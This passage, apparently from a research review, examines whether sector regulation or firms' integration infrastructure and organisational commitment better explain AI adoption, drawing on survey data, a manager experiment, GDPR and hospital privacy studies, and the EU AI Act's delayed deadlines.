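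Even so, this comparison between industries can't show how many American finance firms would have used AI without the sector's rules. If 45% would have, the rules lowered adoption by about 11 points in May. If 25% would have, the rules raised adoption, perhaps because supervision had already made firms put their data and controls in order. The Census figures are compatible with both possibilities.

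Some evidence supports the second possibility, at least for security. Castellacci lists a French study by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini that used firms' characteristics in 2018 to predict which firms would first adopt AI in 2020. Data security systems were one predictor, along with staff training in computing and collecting customer information through a website. Regulation leads some firms to buy such systems, but others buy them because they are large or already depend on computers, and either trait would make them more likely to adopt AI anyway.

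### How little most users do

Counting only whether firms use AI is also a poor way to measure the effect of rules, because rules are much more likely to stop a bank from letting AI approve loans than from using it to summarise meetings.

Most firms that use AI use it in limited ways, according to Bonney and colleagues' supplement to the Census survey, which drew about 117,000 responses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions the supplement covered, which ranged from marketing to human resources. About two-thirds of users relied on AI only to help with tasks that people still did, and 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

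Weighting by employment raises the share of firms that use AI from 18% to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use it. The weighted figure doesn't measure how many employees at the firms using AI use it themselves.

The supplement also covered operational investment, such as staff training, adjusted workflows and spending on new technology. Firms that invested more, and that used AI across more functions, tended to report better commercial performance. They were also more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI, whereas workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no clear link to headcount after controlling for investment and the number of functions using AI. Operational investment is therefore a better sign of serious use than a firm's yes to whether it uses AI. Its link with performance is still only a correlation, and firms that are doing well have more money to spend on training.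 The survey records each firm's sector and size but not which rules it works under, so it cannot show whether regulated firms invest less than other firms of the same size that do the same kind of work.

Only about one in ten businesses responded to the supplement. If firms interested in AI were more likely to respond, the true rates of AI use are lower than reported, but there is no obvious reason why this would inflate the rate for finance more than for retail.

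Executives also report shallow use of AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. A European Commission survey of smaller and mid-sized firms found that 42% used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way (Telecompaper, *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, October 2026).

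### Depth by industry

Yu and colleagues graded the annual filings of the S&P 500, producing one of the few datasets that separate telecoms, vehicle-making, banks and insurers and also measure how deeply companies adopt AI. The table gives some of their results for 2025. The company counts are the smallest numbers that fit the published percentages, and they add up to about 500 across all the industry groups, which matches the size of the index.

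| Industry group | Companies | No sign of current use | On the top two steps | On the top step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 30 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Telecommunication services | 4 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Diversified financial | 41 | 2% | 29% | 7% |
| Automobiles and components | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Retailing | 17 | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| Insurance | 23 | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| Banks | 13 | 8% | 8% | 0% |
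| Capital goods | 49 | 24% | 6% | 2% |
| Utilities | 31 | 48% | 3% | 0% |

Whether banks are ahead or behind in AI adoption depends on the measure. Of the 13 banks, 12 (92%) were using AI in some way, compared with 82% of the whole index. But only one bank reached the top two steps for depth of use, compared with about one in five companies in the index and one in eight outside the technology groups. The choice of measure could therefore support either side of an argument about whether financial rules hold back AI use.

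Eleven of the 13 banks are on the middle step, where AI is part of particular products or processes but the company does not yet stress its financial effect. This bunching could come from a ceiling on adoption or from the way banks write to investors, because Yu and colleagues graded what companies disclosed, and a bank's lawyers may prefer not to promise savings from AI. The published table labels the middle step "Pilot", which understates how far some companies on it have adopted AI. Fiserv, a payments company, was on that step in 2024 although it was already using AI for customer service and fraud detection.

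Differences within finance also suggest that regulation may slow adoption. Among diversified financial companies, which include asset managers and exchanges, 29% reached the top two steps, compared with 8% of banks and insurers. Banks and insurers generally work under closer supervision because depositors and policyholders depend on their staying solvent. But they also tend to have older computer systems and more branches, either of which could slow adoption regardless of regulation.

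The rows for cars and telecoms are nearly worthless as evidence because each covers only four companies. The one vehicle company on the top step is probably Tesla. The table follows standard industry codes, which class Tesla as a carmaker, but elsewhere in the paper Yu and colleagues count it among the seven largest technology companies, all of which received the top score except Apple. The other three vehicle companies are all below the top two steps. Two of the four telecom companies were on the fourth step, so American operators can at least put AI into production and expect money from it under federal security rules that are lighter than the British ones.

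Utilities are as regulated as telecoms but rank near the bottom of the table. So do food producers and makers of materials, which had no companies on the top two steps. An industry's rank depends far more on how much of its work consists of software or information than on how many rules it must follow.

A survey by the consultancy valantic and the Handelsblatt Research Institute, the research arm of a German media group, gives a more favorable picture of the two industries, ranking automotive and telecoms highest on AI maturity. If it is right, it counts against the idea that safety and security rules hold whole industries at the lower levels. But valantic sells digital projects to companies, and a maturity ranking is good marketing because low-ranked firms have a reason to seek its help and high-ranked firms are attractive clients. Such rankings also usually rely on managers' judgement of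 their own firms and combine all uses of AI, so a carmaker's lead may come entirely from AI in its factories and vehicles.

Castellacci's review shows that most firm-level studies record whether a firm has adopted AI but not the type of AI, its source or its purpose. Rules apply to particular uses of AI, so these studies will miss most of the rules' effects, and more data of the same kind would not help much.

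### Why firms say they do not use AI

Eurostat surveys firms that have considered using AI but do not use it, and asks them why. About 70% cite a lack of expertise, 54% cite unclear legal consequences (such as who is liable if an AI system does damage), and 53% cite worries about data protection and privacy. Firms can give more than one reason.

These numbers can support either view. Expertise ranks first, which fits the view that a firm's own investment determines how far it adopts AI. The two legal concerns that come next, each cited by more than half, fit the view that regulation does.

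Firms that already use AI were not asked, and neither were firms that had never considered it. Suppose that 20 firms in every 100 use AI and that eight of the other 80 have considered it. The 54% would then represent only about four firms in every 100. Some of the firms that never considered AI may have been the ones most affected by rules. An engineering manager who knows that nobody can qualify a language model for brake software has no reason to consider one, and so would not be asked why the firm decided against it.

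A bigger problem is that Eurostat puts its question only to firms that considered AI but do not use it. Suppose 200 firms consider AI, 100 adopt it and 100 do not, and 54 of the non-adopters mention unclear law. If 54 of the adopters had the same worry, unclear law did not affect who adopted. If only 20 of them had it, it probably did. The answers to Eurostat's question cannot show which of these is the case.

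The legal reasons are also not mainly about rules specific to regulated industries. Data-protection law covers hotels as well as phone companies, and the survey leaves out banks and insurers. Unclear law is also a different problem from strict law. The electronics company in Sun and Staron's focus groups was waiting for guidance on the AI Act, which could have let it go ahead without any change in the rules. A government could reasonably interpret the 54% as a sign that firms want clearer answers, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a demand for deregulation.

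The reasons firms give also overlap somewhat. A firm without anyone who understands AI will find the law on it harder to read, and may report both a lack of expertise and unclear law when its only problem is the lack of expertise. Telling a statistical office that the law is unclear is also more comfortable than saying that nobody in management was interested.

The reasons managers give for not using AI more are good evidence of what they believe stands in their way, and a specific account, such as one of a project dropped on legal advice, can show that a rule blocked a particular use. But these reasons are poor evidence of which obstacle matters most, because a manager who names two seldom knows whether removing one would have been enough. To find out, researchers need a change in the rules, or an experiment that changes what managers are told about them.

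## How adoption responds to new or changed rules

When a rule changes, researchers can compare the same firms before and after, which avoids many of the problems with comparing sectors. A bank differs from a shop in size, staff and kind of work, but these differences barely change between the month before a new law takes effect and the month after. If the bank's use of AI changes suddenly while use at similar firms the law doesn't cover stays the same, the law is the most likely cause.

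In an invented example, a new rule binds one group of firms and leaves another alone.

| | Using AI before the rule | Using AI a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Unregulated firms | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

Suppose that after a rule takes effect, AI use rises by six percentage points among regulated firms and ten among other firms, leaving the regulated firms six points ahead. If the regulated firms would otherwise have gained ten points too, the rule reduced their use by four points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Comparing the groups only in the later year, or following only the regulated firms, could suggest that the rule did no harm. The estimate assumes that both groups' use would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can check this directly, but similar trends in earlier years make it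 more believable.

A government may loosen a rule because an industry has fallen behind, and the industry's continued slowness may then look like a result of the loosening. Firms also tend to react before a law takes effect, because they usually know about it well in advance. Randomised experiments avoid these problems, but researchers can randomise only what managers read about a law, not the law itself.

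### An experiment with managers

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues ran such an experiment in the United States and reported it in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024). Their earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives the design and the full results. In August 2019 they collected 2,610 responses through an online survey panel. They kept 1,245 after dropping people who were not managers, who worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees or who admitted to not paying full attention. These managers worked in health care, in retail and wholesale, or in a group that combined car-making, transport and distribution.

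Every manager first read a paragraph about the benefits of AI. The control group then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and the explanation of algorithms' decisions, with no mention of law. The other four groups read about one of the following instead:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law that would make firms disclose how they use AI and what effects it has
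- the plans of their own industry's regulator
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and discrimination
- California's new privacy law

The control group also read about the risks of AI, so any difference between it and the other groups should come mainly from the mention of law. The researchers then asked each manager how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4.

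The table shows changes relative to the control group. The percentages in the last three columns are calculated from the working paper's estimates. Small firms are those with annual revenue below $10m.

| Managers read about | All managers (processes) | Small firms | Large firms | Automotive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed general AI law | −0.55 | −19% | −11% | +7% |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 | −16% | −3% | +5% |
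| Existing law | −0.62 | −21% | −10% | +5% |
| A privacy law | −0.44 | −21% | −2% | +15% |

Reading about the general law reduced planned adoption by about 16%. Reading about the industry regulator reduced it by less, and that reduction was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules deter firms less than general ones. That may well be true, but the two estimates differ by only 0.17 of a process, which is less than the margin of error on either, so the experiment does not really show a difference between the two.

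Managers did not plan to spend less on AI overall, but those who read about the general law planned to put about three percentage points more of the AI budget into developing a strategy, which took 15% of the budget on average. The money came mainly from training current staff and buying AI packages, although those reductions were only marginally significant. If managers act this way in practice, regulation slows adoption partly by diverting money from spending that makes AI useful in daily work, and an analyst who measured only investment could easily attribute the slowdown to the firm instead of the regulation.

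Only small firms showed clear reductions in planned adoption. Every estimate for large firms was also negative, but none was distinguishable from zero. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a fixed compliance cost keeps out small firms but is only a minor burden for large ones. The gap between the two groups is uncertain, though. It was widest for the privacy law, and even there chance could just about explain it.

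### Why carmakers seemed not to mind

No treatment reduced planned adoption in the automotive group. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' Brookings summary, suggests that these managers were optimistic because the American road-safety regulator was removing barriers to AI. The managers who read about that regulator learned that it considered its own safety standards an unintended obstacle to driverless cars and preferred voluntary guidance. This was closer to news of deregulation than to news of a rule, so few people would cut their plans after reading it.

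The other three paragraphs were the same ones that managers in other industries read, so they are a fairer test. But the automotive group was only 19% of the sample, or about 230 managers split across five versions of the text. For the general law, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 40%. The fall across the whole sample lies inside that range, so car and transport managers may have reacted like everyone else.

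Reading about the general law did lead carmakers to move almost eight percentage points of their AI budgets into strategy, far more than in the other industries, and to take nearly seven out of training. A carmaker that responds to a rule by planning more and training less may show no change in the number of processes that use AI, but still end up with engineers who use it badly.

The group also represents regulated engineering poorly. It mixed carmakers with hauliers and distributors, and the paragraphs managers read covered disclosure, discrimination, negligence and privacy. Managers were not asked how they would respond to a rule on tool qualification.

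### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment measured what managers said they would do after reading a couple of paragraphs in a survey that took about seven minutes. A real decision involves lawyers, suppliers and a budget, and firms that look into a law may find it milder or harsher than it sounded. The managers had volunteered for an online panel. About three-quarters of them said their firm already used machine learning, and nearly as many said the same of computer vision, although the survey's opening text put the share of companies with any AI built into their processes at 47%. Either the panel's firms were unusually advanced in their use of AI or many respondents defined AI broadly.

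The experiment also dates from 2019, when adopting AI generally meant a project to build or buy a system for one purpose. Employees can now start using a chatbot without a project, a budget or a manager's decision, so an experiment on managers' plans would miss part of the adoption that matters today. The old results may apply better to large engineering projects that still need approval.

The count also weights every process equally, so dropping a customer chatbot counts the same as dropping an automated inspection line. The experiment can show that news of regulation makes managers more cautious, but not whether it limits how deeply firms use AI in the remaining processes.

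### What hospitals did under privacy laws

There is evidence of actual behaviour from American hospitals, though it concerns an older technology than AI. States wrote their own medical privacy laws while hospitals were deciding whether to replace paper files with electronic records. By 2005 only 41% of hospitals had a basic electronic system.

Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied 2,910 hospitals. By 2002 about half the states had laws that stopped hospitals from sharing patients' information without express permission. These states were larger and richer than the others, so comparing hospitals across states would have had the same problem as comparing sectors. It helped that state laws changed 19 times during the study period. Fifteen of those changes loosened protection.

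For their main estimate, Miller and Tucker looked for factors that would make a state more likely to have a privacy law but would not otherwise affect a hospital's choice of software. They used the number of people who had joined the national do-not-call list for telemarketers and the strength of opposition to national identity cards. Using only the differences in law that these measures predicted, they found that privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by 24%.

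One weakness of the method is that people who object to identity cards may also object to electronic medical files, and hospitals may hold back from adopting them to please these people, whether or not there is a law. Miller and Tucker checked this by looking at hospital software that gains nothing from the exchange of data, and found that the laws had no significant effect on its adoption. This makes a general dislike of computers an unlikely explanation, but it does not quite rule out a specific dislike of electronic records.

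In states without a privacy law, each hospital that adopted electronic records made a neighbouring hospital about 7% more likely to adopt them, because the two could then exchange patients' histories, but in states with a law, a neighbour's decision made almost no difference. The law had removed one of the main benefits of the technology, and a hospital could not recover it by hiring more compliance staff. Security rules that keep network data away from outside vendors have a similar effect because they reduce what AI can do for the firm as well as adding paperwork.

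A rule can discourage a technology without mentioning it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, found hospitals one-third less likely to adopt electronic records in states whose rules made such records easier to use in lawsuits. Paper files can also be evidence, but a computer system keeps a fuller record of who did what and when. AI tools also record prompts, outputs and corrections, and a firm worried about litigation could decide to avoid creating such records.

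### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and changed the rules for millions of firms at once. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measures how firms responded, using a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data each firm stored and how much computing it bought every month from 2015 to 2021. The paper compares firms that operated only within the EU with similar American firms in the same industries.

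Two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. They had also cut their computing by 15%. Both figures are large for a law that let firms keep storing and analysing data if they met its conditions.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that data would have had to become 22% more expensive, on average, for firms to cut back this much.

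| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 0.08% |

The figures in the last column are small because most firms spend little on data compared with wages, materials and computing. The same law can therefore seem burdensome to the engineer who runs a firm's data systems and trivial to its finance director. By the definitions used so far, the law is a low barrier for the average firm, but it changed firms' behaviour a good deal in the activities it covered. Larger firms had smaller cost increases, which agrees with the managers' answers.

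The researchers also found that European firms could not easily make up for missing data with more computing, which matters for AI because it needs both. But they did not observe AI use, and their records end before generative AI spread. Some of the missing data may have been unused old customer files that the law was meant to make firms delete, and losing those would not have held back any AI project. The study also excludes multinational companies, which include most large carmakers.

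The drop could look larger than it was if European firms moved data from this provider to a rival or to their own machines. This is probably not the main explanation, because the results were similar when firms that used several providers were excluded, and among start-ups, which seldom own servers. Other work on the GDPR mostly points the same way. Demirer and colleagues cite studies that found less investment in technology ventures and fewer new apps. They also cite one that found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks.

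### One driver-assistance system under two regimes

Rules can also decide when a product reaches customers. Ford's BlueCruise steers, brakes and accelerates on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal safety standard specifically covered such systems, so Ford could release BlueCruise when it judged the system ready. In Europe, Ford first needed type approval, and the United Nations steering regulation that European authorities apply called for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. An authority can approve a technology that existing rules do not provide for, but in the EU the approval is valid only in that authority's country until the European Commission extends it.

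| Where | Ford could offer BlueCruise from |
|---|---|
| United States | 2021 |
| Great Britain | April 2023 |
| Germany | later in 2023 |
| Fifteen European countries | 2024 |

Drivers in Britain waited about two years longer than Americans for Ford's system, and drivers in much of the EU about three. The rules probably caused part of the gap, but Ford had other reasons to start in the United States. It sells far more cars there, and to launch in Europe it had to map motorways and adapt the system to different signs and road markings. Two or three years is best treated as the longest delay the rules could have caused.

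Comparing launch dates alone can be misleading. General Motors began selling a similar system, Super Cruise, in the United States in 2017 but did not go on to sell it in Europe. It had sold its European car business that same year, so it had hardly any customers there.

Mercedes launched Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, in Germany before the United States. German buyers could order it from May 2022. Nevada accepted it in January 2023 and California in June. As a German company, Mercedes might have started in Germany under any rules, but it also had a clear route to approval there, because a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already set out what a maker had to prove. A demanding rule that fits the product may delay a firm less than a general rule written for something else.

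American regulators examine such systems after release. In April 2024 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise after fatal crashes. Ford's early American release therefore carried a risk of recalls and lawsuits, which might lead a cautious firm to delay a release even if no regulator asked it to.

### The AI Act's new dates

Nobody can yet measure how firms respond to the strictest part of the EU's AI Act, because its duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

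| High-risk systems | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | AI for recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into products under EU safety law | AI in medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A telecom operator whose network AI counts as a safety component now has until December 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as does a carmaker that uses AI to rank job applicants. This deadline does not cover the carmaker's braking system, because the Act applies to cars through type approval. Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain uses and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause.

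The main argument for delay was that standards were missing. The Act states its requirements broadly, and a firm that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without the delay, firms would have had to work out for themselves what compliance meant and defend their interpretation to regulators.

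The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), gives preventing legal uncertainty as the reason for the new dates. That reason has little to do with how strict the duties are, since the delay leaves most of them unchanged.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects on this ground. Raposo had already argued that the Act overregulates and sets overly strict requirements for high-risk systems, and considers the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. On this view, a firm that could not afford to comply in August 2026 will not be able to in December 2027 either, so the delay only postpones the problem.

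The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. It adds that unmanaged risks can erode trust and so impede adoption. If customers and staff avoid AI tools that nobody has checked, postponing the checks could slow adoption. There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. In the study of hospitals, privacy protection might have reassured patients, but its net effect on adoption was clearly negative.

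The form of the delay also affected how much firms could know in advance. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the Commission had wanted to tie the new deadlines to the readiness of the standards and other support, but the final law sets fixed dates. Under the original plan, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that the support was in place, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 even if it was not. Firms would have known only the latest possible date. They now know the actual date, but cannot be sure that the standards will be ready by then.

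The timing of the change probably also taught firms that they could wait. From November 2025 to late July 2026, a company with a high-risk system did not know whether its duties would start in August. Companies that prepared on schedule spent the money more than a year before they had to, while those that waited lost nothing. A manager who remembers this may well wait in 2027 too, even if the law does not change again.

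### The content of a rule and doubt about it

A firm can avoid AI because a rule makes using it unprofitable, or because it is still unclear what the rule requires. Loosening the rule helps in the first case, and guidance helps in the second.

Doubt about how a regulator will read a law can, on its own, delay a project. In an invented example, a firm considers an AI system that costs $1m to set up, saves $0.5m a year and will be obsolete in five years. Compliance will cost $0.1m a year if the regulator reads the law leniently, or $0.45m if it reads the law strictly. The firm thinks the two readings are equally likely, and the regulator will publish its guidance in a year.

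| What the firm knows | If it starts now | If it waits a year for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The lenient reading applies | +$1.0m | +$0.6m |
| The strict reading applies | −$0.75m | $0, because it drops the project |
| Either could apply | +$0.125m on average | +$0.3m on average |

When it is unclear which reading of the law applies, the project is worth starting now, but waiting is worth more because the firm avoids the loss if the strict reading turns out to apply. The firm therefore waits. If the law instead clearly set a compliance cost of $0.275m a year, halfway between the two readings, the firm would earn $0.125m and gain nothing by waiting, so it would start at once. The average cost of the rule is the same in both cases, so only the uncertainty delays adoption.

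The example also shows why clearer rules do not always increase AI adoption. If the guidance turns out to be strict, the firm drops a project it might otherwise have tried. Firms start projects sooner only when the clearer rules allow them at a reasonable cost.

In the managers experiment, the paragraph about existing law reduced planned adoption by at least as much as the one about a new general law, although it told managers only about duties their firms already had. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how courts will apply old laws to AI, and they suggest that clear new rules could lead more firms to adopt it. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because managers may have cut back when the reminder made them think of lawsuits, which are a real cost of existing law however clear it is. An additional group that read exactly what the law required and what compliance would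 cost would have helped to separate the effect of legal uncertainty from that of expected lawsuits.

The GDPR's effect also reflects both what the rule requires and doubt about what it requires. Demirer and colleagues point out that the regulation requires "appropriate" protection, which depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk, and does not tell firms which measures are enough. Their 22% estimate therefore includes the effects of security and record-keeping that the law clearly demands, along with whatever firms gave up because they feared a fine. The hospital privacy laws show the effect of a rule's content more clearly, because the loss came from the restriction on disclosing patients' information without permission.

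Safety rules for cars require carmakers to qualify their tools, but it is unclear which evidence an assessor would accept for a language model. Better guidance could settle that question, though it would not remove the duty. If firms could provide the required evidence, some carmakers would start projects that they now postpone. If no current model could meet the requirements, the firms that had been waiting would know that spending more themselves would not help.

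## Integration infrastructure and organisational commitment as explanations

Many firms that work under strict rules get stuck on AI problems that no regulator created, such as an agent that cannot find the right document or funding that runs out after a successful trial. The rival explanation is that integration infrastructure and organisational commitment affect adoption more than the rules do. There is better evidence for this than the twelve-company study offered, but we would expect to see much of the same evidence if rules caused part of the difference between firms.

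### How to measure the two factors

Infrastructure is easier to measure than commitment because an outsider can inspect it. Commitment depends partly on what managers will do when a project disappoints, which nobody can observe in advance. These are some possible measures, each with a way it can mislead.

| Factor | Part | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Shared data access | Share of a product's code, requirements and test records that an agent can search | Outdated documents count as accessible |
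| Infrastructure | Platforms | Working days it takes to connect a new AI tool | A young firm with few systems scores well without spending anything |
| Infrastructure | Automated tests | Share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch | Real faults may be harder to catch |
| Commitment | Budget | AI spending per engineer, recorded before the results are known | Firms book the same cost under different headings |
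| Commitment | Leadership | Whether a named executive is responsible for the results | The title may exist only on paper |
| Commitment | Training | Hours of practice on real work | Courses about company policy may count |
| Commitment | Redesigned workflows | Share of processes whose steps or approvals the firm changed | Deep use of AI is itself a changed workflow |

*Between Policy and Practice* (Neumann, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) describes a German software company with about 150 employees whose policy requires at least two AI training sessions a year. Some staff had never heard of the sessions, and others said that they only explained the company's AI guideline. A researcher who read only the policy would record the firm as committed, even though the developers' accounts suggest that it provided no useful training.

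Questionnaires have a different weakness. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) reports a survey that asked 245 people whether their firm had the money, technical infrastructure and skills for AI, and whether their industry had adequate regulatory support for it. One person answered for the whole firm, so an optimistic respondent would tend to rate everything highly. The regulatory question also measures support rather than burden. A carmaker that finds its rules heavy but clear and a bakery that faces hardly any could both agree that support is adequate.

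Castellacci divides what firms need for AI into specialised staff, data and computing infrastructure, and organisational capacity. Organisational capacity is managers' ability to redesign work, absorb disruption and keep a project going past the pilot. Firms can hire engineers and rent servers much more easily than they can buy the ability to change their routines. Castellacci thinks generative AI is easy to purchase but demands a lot of organisational capacity, because it changes how people work. If so, budget alone is a poor measure of a firm's commitment to generative AI.

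### The supplier with the older code-review system

The automotive safety supplier uses Gerrit, which works less well with agents than GitHub. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues treat this as a problem of retrofitting, because firms set up many of their toolchains before language models came into use, and toolmakers have added AI features at different speeds.

To review code on its own, an agent has to detect a proposed change, read it alongside the requirement it should satisfy, start the tests, post comments where human reviewers will see them, and keep a record. GitHub and the AI vendors have built most of the integrations this requires for GitHub's users. A firm that uses Gerrit may have to build and maintain some of them itself. Until it does, its engineers have to copy the material into an assistant and copy the answer back.

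If an assistant saves 20 minutes on each review but the copying takes 15, the engineer gains 5 minutes. A proper connection that cuts the copying to 1 minute raises the gain to 19 minutes with the same model. Small jobs that were not worth 15 minutes of copying also become worth handing over. Infrastructure therefore raises maturity by making many more tasks worth giving to AI and by letting an agent take charge of a whole task, which is the difference between Level 1 and Level 2.

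The supplier had reached Level 2 despite the poor connection with Gerrit, so the connection hindered adoption but did not prevent it. A better connection would save preparation time, but the supplier's two-reviewer rule would limit any further gain.

The supplier used Gerrit because of its safety work. An analyst who recorded "old toolchain" as the main cause and "safety rules" as a separate, weaker cause would therefore attribute part of regulation's effect to infrastructure.

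Access to data matters as much as the connections between tools. In an example that Castellacci takes from the World Economic Forum, the consultancy KPMG bought an assistant that the software company SAP also sells to KPMG's competitors. KPMG gave it 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations, selected from three million documents. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Companies tend to publicise their successes, so these figures are probably not typical, but the example shows how buyers of the same product can get very different value from it.

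Spending on data access has limits too. The automotive company that built the risk-assessment system also built a search layer over its internal documents. It worked well for simple questions about well-organised documents but failed on questions that cut across several documents. Mapping how the documents relate made the results more precise, but the company could not reuse the set-up for other systems. In the earlier worked example, a firm pays for integration once, whatever its size. If every large codebase needs its own set-up, big firms lose part of the advantage of paying only once, and a firm can invest heavily for years without getting past Level 2.

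### What commitment adds

At the Level 1 companies in the twelve-company study, developers chose their own tools and worked out how to use them with little guidance from the company. One engineer might find an excellent way to generate tests while a colleague gave up on AI after a week. Organisational commitment can turn individual discoveries into team practice, because somebody has to pay for the connections, give people time to learn and change who approves what.

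Pressure to use AI can also come from other departments, not just from management. An interviewee at one small data-analytics company said that AI had become almost necessary in the early stages of development because the departments handling later stages had become so much faster. AI use could spread this way without a plan or a budget for it.

In a small study, Neumann and colleagues compared three German organisations with very different policies. They interviewed 17 people between March and May 2025 and read internal documents.

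| Organisation | How it controlled AI tools | Practical AI training | How staff used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carmaker's software site, about 450 people | Compliance staff and top management chose the tools | None | As a personal assistant |
| Software company, about 150 people | List of approved tools, expert group, written guideline | None | As a personal assistant |
| Consultancy, 8 people | Almost no formal control | None | As a personal assistant |

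The consultancy did not use AI more deeply than both of the other organisations, though it would be expected to if controls determined depth of use. All three lacked training. Both findings fit the view that commitment matters more than controls. But three organisations are a very small sample, and most of the consultancy's staff coached software teams, a job with little work that an agent could take over. Agents were also less capable in early 2025, so more commitment might not have led to much deeper use at the time.

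The interviews are more useful for showing where restrictions come from. The software company's guideline allowed staff to use AI-generated content only after two authorised people had approved it by email. Neumann and colleagues judged the rule unworkable. The EU's AI Act requires nothing similar for ordinary code assistants, so the managers who wrote the guideline chose the rule themselves. At the carmaker, where the compliance department had not approved ChatGPT, developers used it anyway and described this as "private time".

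The law gave managers at both companies a reason to be careful, but the managers decided what form that care took. A developer at either company could still reasonably tell an interviewer that regulation was slowing AI down. Neumann and colleagues conclude that firms turn legal pressure into policies without looking at how people use the tools. The carmaker's developers also complained about the effort of giving AI enough context and checking its output. The researchers did not report tool qualification as a barrier, perhaps because developers there worked on cockpit software and update processes rather than brake code.

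The law is still part of the explanation, since the software company might never have written its guideline without data-protection law and the AI Act. But two firms can turn the same law into very different restrictions, and a firm with a capable legal team and managers who know the tools will probably write better ones.

Commitment can also get a firm past a legal obstacle. A clinician told Yu and Talwalkar that colleagues had at first shown little interest in AI, but that more were trying it after their institution launched a secure, hospital-wide language model. The strict privacy rules that govern American hospitals may have kept doctors away from public chatbots, but this hospital had the means to provide a secure alternative.

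### Whether regulated firms have a head start

*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that regulated firms might find serious AI use easier because they already document their work. It turns the Act's duties into 12 short instructions for agile teams, which deliver software in cycles of a few weeks. For example, teams should regularly have people review AI output, and should document their work so that AI's influence is traceable. Eleven practitioners rated each instruction from 1 to 5 and then explained their ratings in interviews in October and November 2025.

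The median feasibility rating was 5 for human review but only 3 for documenting AI's influence. Teams that already used checklists and regular reviews saw the guideline as a small addition, while teams without them would have had to build them first. Participants from regulated industries did not find the guideline any easier to apply. Schrader and colleagues conclude that industry regulation "builds awareness but not capacity". An established way for compliance staff and developers to work together did help, but some heavily regulated firms evidently lack one.

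The finding is useful to anyone who assumes that a supervised firm must be well organised, but it is weak evidence on AI maturity. The participants rated how practical a compliance guideline seemed, and a team could find it practical while using very little AI. It is also almost self-evident that teams with good documentation habits find further documentation easier. The study had 11 participants, and Schrader and colleagues call the patterns working hypotheses. Neumann and Schrader worked on both studies, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

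Nott's review of generative AI in cybersecurity found that regulated sectors were better prepared. However, it relied on published documents, whereas Schrader and colleagues talked to practitioners. Both findings could be right if regulated organisations have the committees and policies but their software teams lack the time and tools to use them.

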